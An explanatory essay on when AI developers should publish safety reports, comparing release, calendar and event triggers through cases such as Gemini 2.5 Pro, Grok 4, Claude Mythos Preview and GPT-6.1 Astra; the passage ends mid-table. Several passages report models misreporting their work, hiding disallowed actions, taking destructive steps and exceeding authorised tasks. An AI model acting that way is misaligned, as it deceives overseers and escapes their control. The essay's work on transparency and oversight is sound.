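# When AI Developers Should Publish Safety Reports: Calendar Intervals, Event Triggers and Model Releases

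## What safety reports contain and what can make one due

Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) publish safety reports that describe what those models can do, what serious harm they could cause and what the company does to prevent it. Some companies do so voluntarily, and some laws now require it. A report might be due when a company releases a model, on fixed dates or after something goes wrong, and the choice of rule can change what outsiders learn about the company. For example, if a company uses a new model internally for four months and never releases it, a rule that applies only at release would never require a report on that model.

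### The four documents

A safety framework is a company's standing document on how it will assess and limit severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve such frameworks, the earliest from September 2023. Nine define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk unless the company adds protections. OpenAI, for example, set one threshold at the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and committed not to deploy a model that reached it until the risk had been sufficiently reduced. Regulators, researchers and employees who want to hold a company to its word can learn from its framework what it promises to do about a dangerous model, but not whether it has such a model.

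A system card (some developers call it a model card) reports on a single model and usually comes out on the day of release. Under the OpenAI framework that METR quoted, the company will publish the scope of its testing for major deployments, the results in each risk category it tracks, its reasons for deploying and, for a model above a "High" threshold, the safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise any of this. David Robinson, who led the writing of these reports until he resigned, said they appear "with each major launch", in a statement that the blogger Zvi reproduced in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Customers read system cards when deciding whether to build on a model, and journalists and safety researchers read them to compare one model with the last.

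A risk report covers a whole company at a given date. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines it as a compilation of the evidence on current and near-future catastrophic risk at one company. This includes incidents, lapses from the company's own commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits to similar reports in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its reports cover every publicly deployed model and some internal ones. They describe the threat models (the specific ways a model might cause harm), the test results and the protections in place, and they explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The readers include the company's board, at least 200 employees who receive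 the unredacted text, and sometimes outside reviewers.

Redwood Research contrast the risk report with the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. They worry that researchers who write a safety case start out arguing for safety, under pressure to make their employer look good, when the employer would probably go ahead anyway. They also consider the objection that the burden of proof should lie with the developer. Evidence will be sparse and companies can avoid looking for it, so it is more useful to find that a company cannot show its system is safe than that nobody has shown it is dangerous. Redwood Research accept the principle but expect that in practice companies would write bad safety cases and nobody would stop them. They would put a safety case inside the risk report, for others to criticise. The contents page of Anthropic's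 *Risk Report* (2026), from August, suggests a similar mixture, since the chapter on misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) contains an argument in eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations.

A safety case supports a decision, so it makes most sense just before a company makes that decision. A company can write a risk report on any date, because the report describes a state of affairs.

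An incident report describes one thing that went wrong, which model did it, whom it affected and what the company has changed since. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports having such reports in addition to disclosures before release, because even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every serious harm, and some harms appear only once many people use a model. The main readers are government bodies, affected parties and legislators, who want to know what the company looked at as well as what it found. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents in 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully said which period, models and types of test were covered by the 141,006 runs it had reviewed.

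### What starts the clock

A release trigger makes a report due when a company makes a model available outside the company. A calendar trigger makes one due at fixed intervals, whatever has happened. An event trigger makes one due when a specified event occurs, such as an accident or a jump in capability.

Most real rules combine more than one kind of trigger. In the framework that METR quoted, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model's risks for its first external deployment, then again for any later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. The usual combination is a significant change or every N months, whichever is sooner. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or earlier if their performance has risen sixfold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI follows the same pattern, with a limit of six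 months for a company's most capable models. The calendar part of such a rule produces backstop reports, which catch changes too small or too gradual to trigger a report on their own.

Suppose the event clause requires a report once some quantity has grown by a factor of k since the last report, and the calendar clause requires one after N months. The event clause comes first only if the quantity doubles faster than once every N / log₂(k) months. For Naver's rule, with N = 3 and k = 6, that means a doubling every 1.2 months, or about five weeks. At any slower pace, the sixfold clause never takes effect and the rule is simply quarterly. An earlier Anthropic framework used a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, so effective compute had to double at least every three months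 for the event clause to come first. A company could make the event clause matter more by lowering k, but it would then have to measure more often and argue more often about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Most of these examples set when a company evaluates its models, not when it publishes the results. The publication date is the one that matters to outside readers, because a company can test its models every quarter and publish nothing. OpenAI's framework applied to agents deployed only within the company if they represented a substantial advance in capability, but OpenAI promised to publish results only for "major deployments".

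### Four tests for a trigger

Four questions allow a comparison between rules as different as a launch-day system card and an accident report:

- How old does the information get before a new report replaces it?
- Can an outsider tell that a report is due?
- What escapes the trigger?
- What does the report cost, in work and in quality?

Calendar deadlines are the easiest for outsiders to check, since anyone can see that a date has passed. Launches are public too, though people may disagree about whether a limited preview or a quiet update counts as one. Event triggers are the hardest to check, because usually only the company knows whether the event has happened. For example, Anthropic commits to publishing an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed, but nobody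 outside the company can see when it makes that determination.

A release trigger misses models that a company uses but does not release, and these may be the ones that matter most. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for a warning that the gap between AI power and human control is widening. Business Standard's summary of that reporting, *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, repeats the claim that some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. Outsiders have no good way to check these second-hand accounts, which is the problem with waiting for a release before requiring a report.

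A release trigger can also miss changes within a single model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. AISI notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that notable jumps in capability do not always need a new release. Calendar triggers leave a smaller gap, because a report that describes the company on one day can leave out a model that the company adopted and retired between two such days.

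A full risk report takes considerable work. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Outside review adds more work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined one part of an earlier report and drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Redwood Research call detailed reports with third-party review "somewhat expensive and complex", and suggest that companies might commit to the full version only once their models reach some level of capability. Quality can suffer under any trigger, since a launch date gives writers a reason to hurry and a quarterly deadline gives them a reason to copy the last report when they have little new to tell.

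### How old the information gets

The age of the information is the only test that reduces to arithmetic. Let T be the interval between publications, and let L be the lag between a report's coverage date and its publication. The coverage date is the date up to which the report's information is complete, which medicines regulators call the data lock point. The newest information available to a reader is L old on the day a report is published and L + T old just before the next one appears. Its average age over time is L + T/2.

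If reports come out every six months with a one-month lag, the information in the latest report is between one and seven months old, and four months old on average. If they come out every three months with the same lag, it is at most four months old, and two and a half months old on average.

A one-month lag between the end of the period a report covers and its publication is realistic. Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That 30-day gap is the longest the company's policy allows. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5, so the report missed that model. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year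 earlier but now seems like quite a while.

L is hard to shorten because some of the lag is spent improving the report. For its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic gathered evidence up to 20 August, sent the draft to METR and an internal review team, and then revised it in response. Its current policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. If a company spent a month writing and then waited another month for those comments before publishing, L would be two months, and even readers of quarterly reports would at times rely on information five months old.

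The formula gives an upper limit only if T is fixed. Under a release trigger, T is the time between launches, which the company decides. Old information may still be correct if nothing has changed, so how much the gap matters depends on how much can change in four months, or in seven.

One rough gauge is the length of task that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the duration of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed with a given probability. In May 2026 AISI estimated from METR's data that the horizon for 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. (AISI's separate estimate for its own cybersecurity tasks was 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend.) In June, Anthropic's *When AI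 builds itself* also put the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. If D is the doubling time, task length grows by a factor of 2^((L+T)/D) between a report's coverage date and the next publication. With D at four months:

| Interval T | Lag L | Average age | Greatest age | Growth in task length at greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months | 3.4-fold |
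| 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | 5 months | 2.4-fold |

Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 can do tasks that take a person 12 hours. If task length doubles every four months, that would grow to about 40 hours, a full working week, in seven months. A reader who will tolerate at most one doubling before the next report needs the reporting interval plus the lag (L + T) to be no longer than the doubling time (D). When task length doubled every seven months, a report every six months with a one-month lag just met this condition. With a doubling time of four months and the same lag, reports must come at least every three months.

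This arithmetic illustrates speed but doesn't measure risk. AISI describes time horizons as inexact predictors of performance, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and succeed at others that people find hard. It also warns that the fitted curve is not a forecast. The newest models are close to the limit of what the existing tasks can measure. Risk also depends on much besides capability, including whether safeguards are switched on. According to The Next Web, the August 2026 report revealed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months.

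## System cards published at release: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and the models of 2026

Reporting on a model at its release began in research and spread through voluntary pledges. Google was among the first to propose model cards, in 2019, as TechCrunch noted in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google and other leading companies promised a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the state of the art at the time. According to Nolan and Kahn (2025) in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Google agreed to include its safety evaluations (with tests for dangerous capabilities, where it was responsible to publish them), the model's significant limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. A G7 code of conduct followed in October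 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include similar promises of transparency.

The White House pledge tied the report to a release but, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, set no deadline. It also applied only to releases that were "major", "public" and ahead of the state of the art, and the companies judged which releases qualified. Their safety frameworks have similar gaps. OpenAI's promise covers only "major deployments", and Google DeepMind's sets no publication date. In 2025 three companies released prominent models without a card, and each dispute centered on the meaning of one word in these promises.

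### Gemini 2.5 Pro and "experimental"

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 (Promptfoo, 2025). Google claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it almost certainly fell under the White House pledge. But Google called the release "experimental" and planned to publish the card later. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Google's general policy is to publish technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage.

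The "experimental" label had little to do with how many people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Google offered the model through two of its public services, with some limits, and was making it widely available to American college students. If a report is due only once a model stops being experimental, the company can postpone the report by keeping the label.

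Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. It listed Frontier Safety Framework tests among those staff had run, but gave no results from them. It did give results for ordinary content safety, such as a 3.6-point fall in policy violations for text compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google said reports on dangerous capabilities would follow "at regular cadences", with one "coming soon". It had moved the results that matter most for severe risk from the release to a regular schedule, without giving any dates.

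Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the delay suggested that Google had not finished testing. He said Google might instead have finished but now be holding back its results until all its users had the model. Google said it had tested the model before release. Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish its fuller technical report once per model family, because versions that Google later adapts for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original.

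Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, 45 days after the model's launch, reported that the model had not reached any critical capability level, Google's term for its dangerous-capability thresholds. But the model had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the critical level as an early warning. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on protections. The 16 April version of the card did not mention this warning.

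A longer report came in late June, about three months after launch. In August, 60 British lawmakers asked Google in an open letter to define deployment as the point when the public can access a model, and to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline for every release. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined its models (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Under the lawmakers' definition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's report would have been due in March, whatever Google called the release.

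### GPT-4.1 and "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. By the next day, a spokesperson had told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model" (reproduced in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. It published a system card for those two models the same week, which it described as the first under a new version of its safety framework. OpenAI reported that neither model reached its "High" threshold in any category.

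The benchmark figures that Google collected for its own cards, mostly from other companies' announcements, partly support OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 scored 83.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, o3 scored 69.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%. But o3 came out on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. The OpenAI models in Google's earlier table, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, had scored 49.3% and 38.0% on the same coding test. When GPT-4.1 launched, it was ahead of both at coding and behind both at science, so whether it counted as a frontier model depended on the test and the date of the comparison.

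OpenAI's reading also fits the wording of the White House pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. But a model can be weaker than its maker's best and still be more dangerous than the last model of its kind that the company reported on. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the threshold at which it would have considered the model unsafe to release. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

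A law can avoid part of this argument if it defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training. That amount can be checked, although a company can still improve a model in ways that use little additional computing power.

### Grok 4 and "release"

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, going by eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*. Eight days later there was still no card, and xAI did not answer when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. xAI had not joined the White House pledge. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which called for transparency about a model's risks without requiring it on the day of release.

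xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, 42 days after launch. A post on LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, calls it the company's first model card. It named expert-level biology as the area of highest concern. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, where human experts score 22.1%, the version of Grok 4 in xAI's consumer apps scored 71%. xAI had put filters on biological and chemical weapons topics and judged the overall risk low. Outsiders could not begin to check that judgement until the model had been in use for six weeks.

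The delay also changed what the card described. Soon after launch, xAI found that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and changed the model's instructions. The card covers the versions "now available to our customers", and the measures it describes for reducing deception and bias rely heavily on the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). Its results therefore describe Grok 4 as of August and may not hold for the product people used in July.

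xAI's standards changed over the same summer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a draft of xAI's safety framework contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version, released in August, did not. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. Nothing in this proves that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. If the card had come out with the model in July, though, readers could have compared its results with the draft while the draft still stood.

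### The gap in days

| Model | First public access | First card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No card |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 1 day at most |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026, in the code editor Cursor | None at launch, as Forkast's account implies | No card at launch |

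These gaps are hard to measure because companies revise their cards and sometimes date them imprecisely. The date on the Grok 4 card is the date of its last update, so xAI may have published a first version slightly earlier. Google's update of 9 May also replaced figures for the model it had launched in March. That model's lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro in following instructions was 12.6 points in the April card but 4.3 points in the May card, because Google had changed its tests. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives its publication date only as "February 2026", so readers can't tell whether it appeared with the model or three weeks later.

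Publication of system cards in 2026 was uneven even within one company. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities in three areas. Three months later the company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5. Forkast considered the missing system card more important than what the company had shipped. It contrasted the launch with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which documented cases in which the model claimed work it had not done, took destructive actions on resources nobody had named, and went beyond what its user intended.

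A delay of a few weeks in publishing a system card matters more when models follow each other quickly. Google released four of its smaller Gemini Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Gemini 3.8 Flash arrived on 2 September 2026, three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash. If the card for 3.7 Flash had taken 22 days, as the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did, it would have come out at about the same time as the model's replacement. Google kept delaying its flagship, the latest Gemini Pro, so a rule requiring a report at each release would have produced four reports on the small models in that period and none on the large one.

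### Would a stricter release rule help?

One response to these cases is to forbid a company from releasing a model until it has published the report. The main objection is that this would produce bad reports. Launches are already complicated and companies are in a hurry to release models, so managers would push to have the report ready by launch day even if its quality suffered. Much of that pressure would fall on safety researchers, who would drop other work to write quickly.

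Requiring reports at release can also give the impression that a model becomes dangerous when the public gets it. By then staff have usually been using it for some time, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview, and a thief could already have stolen it. Even people who know this may come to treat release as the deadline for safety work, because that is when the reports are due. The lack of coverage before release would matter most if a company's internal models moved far ahead of its public ones, for example by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate.

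The events of 2025 are a poor test of the claim about rushing because no report delayed a launch. Google and xAI released their models first and wrote their reports afterwards. Google's first card came late and still had little detail, so extra time does not guarantee a better report. But both companies said they had run safety tests before release, which suggests that a company could publish at least the main results at launch, since it needs them anyway to decide whether to release the model.

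A softer rule would give companies a month after release to publish. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have met that deadline despite leaving out the dangerous-capability results, and xAI's card for Grok 4 would have missed it by 12 days. GPT-4.1 would still have had no report, because OpenAI disputed whether it owed one. A rule with a grace period must therefore also define which models it covers and list what the report must contain.

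Developers could instead report every quarter, regardless of when they release models. This spreads out the work and can also cover internal models. A quarterly rule could require a section on any unreleased model that is clearly more capable than the public ones and that staff have used for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, this requirement could apply only above a certain level of capability and let the company wait a few months before publishing. The drawback is that some models would go unreported for longer. If each report came out a month after the quarter it covers, a model released just after a quarter ended would go unreported for four months, nearly three times as long as Grok 4 did.

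During that wait, outsiders have to treat the last model's results as evidence about the new one. Google reasons the same way internally. It sets its alert thresholds low enough that if a model stays below them, no successor should reach the critical level before the next round of tests. This works as long as capabilities grow by less than the gap between the two levels from one round to the next. Google says its tests of Gemini 2.0 gave it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, and later tests found that it had not. But those tests also found that Gemini 2.5 had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so the margin there had shrunk within one generation.

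Google applied the same reasoning to the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that followed in May. It repeated only part of its cybersecurity tests and relied on the March version's results for biological and other weapons, automated AI research and deception. Reusing results saves a great deal of work when the changes between versions are small, but after large changes the old results may not describe the new model.

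One suggestion for the size of the safety margin is that a company's protections should be good enough for any model it has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the company would have to plan for tasks almost three times as long as today's. If progress sped up sharply, for instance because AI systems took over much of AI research, no company could keep such a margin, and reports would have to come more often.

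Requiring the report before staff start using a model internally would, in principle, catch the risk earlier, but it would also make the rush worse. The rule would be complicated to write because companies train and use many intermediate versions. Companies would also resist publishing details of products they had not announced.

### What a release trigger does well

The best argument for tying reports to releases is that outsiders notice when a report is missing. Reporters noticed within a day that GPT-4.1 had no system card. Fortune had a statement from Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro eight days after its launch, and published its story on Grok 4 eight days after that model's launch. The reporters did this without a regulator or any access to the companies. Google's "regular cadences", by contrast, gave them no date to check.

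Publicity did not reliably get companies to publish reports. Google published a card a week after Nolan and Kahn's first article, and xAI took another month, though either company might have published without the publicity. OpenAI did not change its position on GPT-4.1. Bankston concluded that lawmakers would need to write requirements that companies "can't shirk", and California law now requires a report at release.

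If a binding rule requires the report before release, a slow company loses sales, whereas a company allowed to publish later earns money while its customers use a model whose risks they cannot look up. Requiring the report first therefore gives companies a much stronger incentive to finish it, but also to rush it. The sensible compromise would be to require only a short card on launch day, with the dangerous-capability results and the safeguards in place, and the longer analysis by a fixed date afterwards. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly the reverse, since it gave benchmark scores and left the dangerous-capability results for later.

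Making release too burdensome could also lead a company to keep its strongest models to itself and use them to speed up its own research, where outsiders would see even less of them. Some people therefore want auditors to assess the whole company instead of each model. The auditors would check whether the company's policies on when to test and what to publish are adequate, and whether staff follow them. This would cover unreleased models, but readers would depend on the auditors to disclose what they found.

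### How the frameworks score on frequency

Few companies have committed to a regular schedule even for testing. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which were based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On how often a company will evaluate its models, Anthropic scored 100% because it was the only one to specify both a fixed interval and an amount of additional computing power. Naver scored 90% for its quarterly rule. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less because they did not commit to a regular schedule.

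METR, by contrast, found provisions on evaluation frequency in nine of the same twelve frameworks. The two counts differ because METR included any mention of timing, even a promise to test before deployment. Only three frameworks lack such a provision, so at least four of the seven low scorers say something about when they test but do not commit to a regular schedule. For those companies, the next evaluation may depend on when they decide to launch something.

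The scores are a limited guide to good practice. Naver scored 90% for a sixfold clause that would rarely apply, and its framework scored only 10% overall. Anthropic scored 100% for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues also graded companies' written commitments, which they warn companies may not follow. They cite Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

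## Claude Mythos Preview and the reporting of models used before release

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) states that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. A system card published on launch day comes too late for such a period, when a newer model may already be writing the company's code and helping to train its successor.

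### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic saw early signs in training that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use an early version widely, the company spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment for some assurance that it would not damage internal systems. This was Anthropic's first such review, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

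During those six weeks, Anthropic's latest public assessment of its overall risk was its February Risk Report, in which the most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic seems to have published the report on the day staff got access to Mythos Preview, so it was already one model behind when it came out. Anthropic's policy extends Risk Reports to an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Leaving Mythos Preview out may have complied with this policy, since staff had barely begun to use the model and the determination was Anthropic's to make.

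On 7 April Anthropic published a system card of about 245 pages, a technical post on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk that the model might act harmfully on its own. Anthropic judged this risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. By then its staff were using the model heavily to write code, generate data and work as an autonomous agent, sometimes with little human involvement. The update considers six ways the model could cause harm, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It leaves out harm through customers' use because so few customers had access. The risks it assesses therefore had little to do with the announcement, and most had existed in some form since February.

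Anthropic's policy required it to discuss a "significantly more capable" model only if it released the model. The system card is inconsistent about whether Claude Mythos Preview had been released. A footnote states that the model "has not been released", while the main text describes a decision to release it to a small number of partners. Anthropic published the discussion anyway, but a more reluctant company could have treated the model as unreleased and published no discussion.

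The delay made the April documents more informative. Early internal versions had sometimes taken actions that were clearly not allowed and, in rare cases, had seemed to hide them. Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, some of which had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. A report written on 24 February would have been based on little more than a one-day review. As with launch-day cards, this is a reason to publish a short report first and a longer one later.

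Anthropic had six weeks of experience to draw on but still had to correct the update within three days. It clarified, for instance, that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of a monitoring system.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model without a release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the model because of poor results in internal safety tests, so no release trigger applied.

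Most of what the public learned came from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better at completing complex tasks and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

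The two accounts give more information than a release trigger would have produced, but much less than a system card would. Neither includes a test score, the number of staff who had used the model, how long they had used it or what safeguards were in place. Jain said OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That statement does not specify the bar for models that only its staff use.

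According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will still use Astra's base model for future generations of GPT-6, and plans to find the cause of the problems and train the model to behave better. The failed tests are therefore relevant to anyone assessing Astra's successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. The title of its section on internal deployment names only the two GPT-6.2 models.

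OpenAI had been more forthcoming about an earlier model before its release. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It also said it was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The model's system card followed 27 days later. So a company can warn the public about an unreleased model without publishing a full report on it. In both cases, though, OpenAI decided how much to disclose and when.

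Shelved models should arguably face lighter reporting requirements. OpenAI shelved its model in response to safety testing, as a company should, and a duty to publish embarrassing results might discourage other companies from testing hard. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid most of this problem and preserve the results, which are probably more informative than those of a model that passed.

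### Why internal models have no launch day

When a company launches a model, the version, date and group of users are usually fixed. When a model is used inside the company, people keep training it, connect it to new systems and put it back into use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that there is probably no single natural time to report on a model used internally.

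It can be hard to say which model a report describes, as it was with Mythos Preview. Anthropic saved versions at several points in training and kept some without safeguards for testing. Most results in the system card come from the final version, but Anthropic ran the slower biology tests on an earlier version without safeguards. The card also describes some misbehaviour that Anthropic saw only in early internal versions. A report in February would have described a model that staff were about to replace.

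Risk can also change while the model stays the same. A company might let the model run for days instead of minutes, give it access to the computers that train other models, or stop having a person review the code it writes. Even people inside the company would not see these changes as releases.

Small changes also add up quickly. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 4% a week, which is too little to seem significant, but by 68% over three months. A company that compares each version only with last week's may never find a change big enough to report.

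### A decision tree for internal reports

Delaney and colleagues propose three questions to deal with this. The reports they propose would go to a regulator, with redacted summaries for the public. Details of how a company guards against its own staff would go in a confidential annex, because publishing them could help a malicious employee.

A company first asks whether the system poses a higher risk than anything it has deployed publicly. The system might be more capable, have fewer safeguards or have been through a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out, such as training to reason in a form that people cannot read. If the risk is not higher, the company has only its basic legal duties. Minor changes to a system it has already assessed, such as a bug fix or a new system prompt, do not count by themselves.

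The company then asks whether something has invalidated its last safety case. Delaney and colleagues divide the safety case into means (whether the model could do serious harm), motive (whether it is inclined to) and opportunity (whether it could get the chance without being caught). If the risk from any of these has risen, the company must update the safety case within 14 days. The update must be comprehensive if the old argument has largely failed, or targeted if only part of it has. The company also needs a new safety case after a serious and unforeseen incident, and a company that has never written one must start with a full report.

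If nothing has invalidated the safety case, the company must still write a backstop report once three months have passed since its last report. The backstop report can be much like the previous one.

Suppose a company starts using a model called Q on 1 March. Q is more capable than anything the company has released, and no safety case exists, so a full report is due by 15 March. In the report, the company argues that Q lacks the means to do much harm, because it fails at nearly all long hacking tasks, and that it lacks the opportunity, because a person reviews every change it makes to training code.

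On 20 April the company gives Q a tool for searching internal documents. This minor change can wait for the next quarterly report. But if the tool let Q start training runs without approval, the argument about human review would no longer hold, and the company would have to issue a targeted update by 4 May. Delaney and colleagues list "adding a single new tool" as an example of a minor change, which is reasonable for most tools but would create a bad loophole for a few.

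Suppose it was only the search tool. On 4 May, after more training, Q completes half of the hacking tasks. The argument about means no longer holds, so the company must publish a comprehensive update by 18 May. A purely quarterly rule would have let the company wait until 15 June.

Little happens after that, and a backstop report is due on 18 August, three months after the last report. The company can reuse test results that are still valid and update figures such as usage, security incidents and the number of people with access. While compiling the report, staff may find that a dozen small improvements have made Q considerably riskier, which is the kind of change the backstop is meant to catch.

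The tree depends heavily on how specific the safety case is. A later test could contradict the claim that "Q completes fewer than 5% of these hacking tasks", but almost no result would contradict "Q's capabilities remain limited". A company that wanted to report less often could therefore write vaguer safety cases, and a regulator would need to reject them at the start. Companies could help by listing in advance what would change their minds, as Anthropic does in a section of its update on Mythos Preview.

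The standard for the safety case is also weak. The company must argue that internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than AI systems already available to the public. If a careless competitor releases a dangerous model, that argument becomes easier, even though nothing inside the company has become safer. Charnock and colleagues worry that developers could similarly point to a competitor's weaker governance to excuse their own.

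### Significant change or 90 days

Charnock and colleagues propose a simpler rule, under which a developer would report whenever its use of internal models changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They borrow the idea of an invalidated safety case as one way to define a significant change. They also agree that a report should be longer when more has changed.

The two rules differ mainly in which models they cover. Delaney and colleagues cover models that are riskier than the company's public ones. Charnock and colleagues focus on the work a model does, and include any model that a company uses internally for privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or safety testing, even if customers can use the same model. They would also have companies report new uses of this kind when the existing safety case already covers the risk. Although this means more reports,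 it seems right for a released model that gradually takes over the company's research, because its opportunities to do harm change even though the model doesn't.

Applying the rules to Mythos Preview, with 24 February as the start of internal use and the date of the last report, gives very different deadlines:

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Days after internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| Report before internal use | 24 February | 0 |
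| Delaney and colleagues: comprehensive update | 10 March | 14 |
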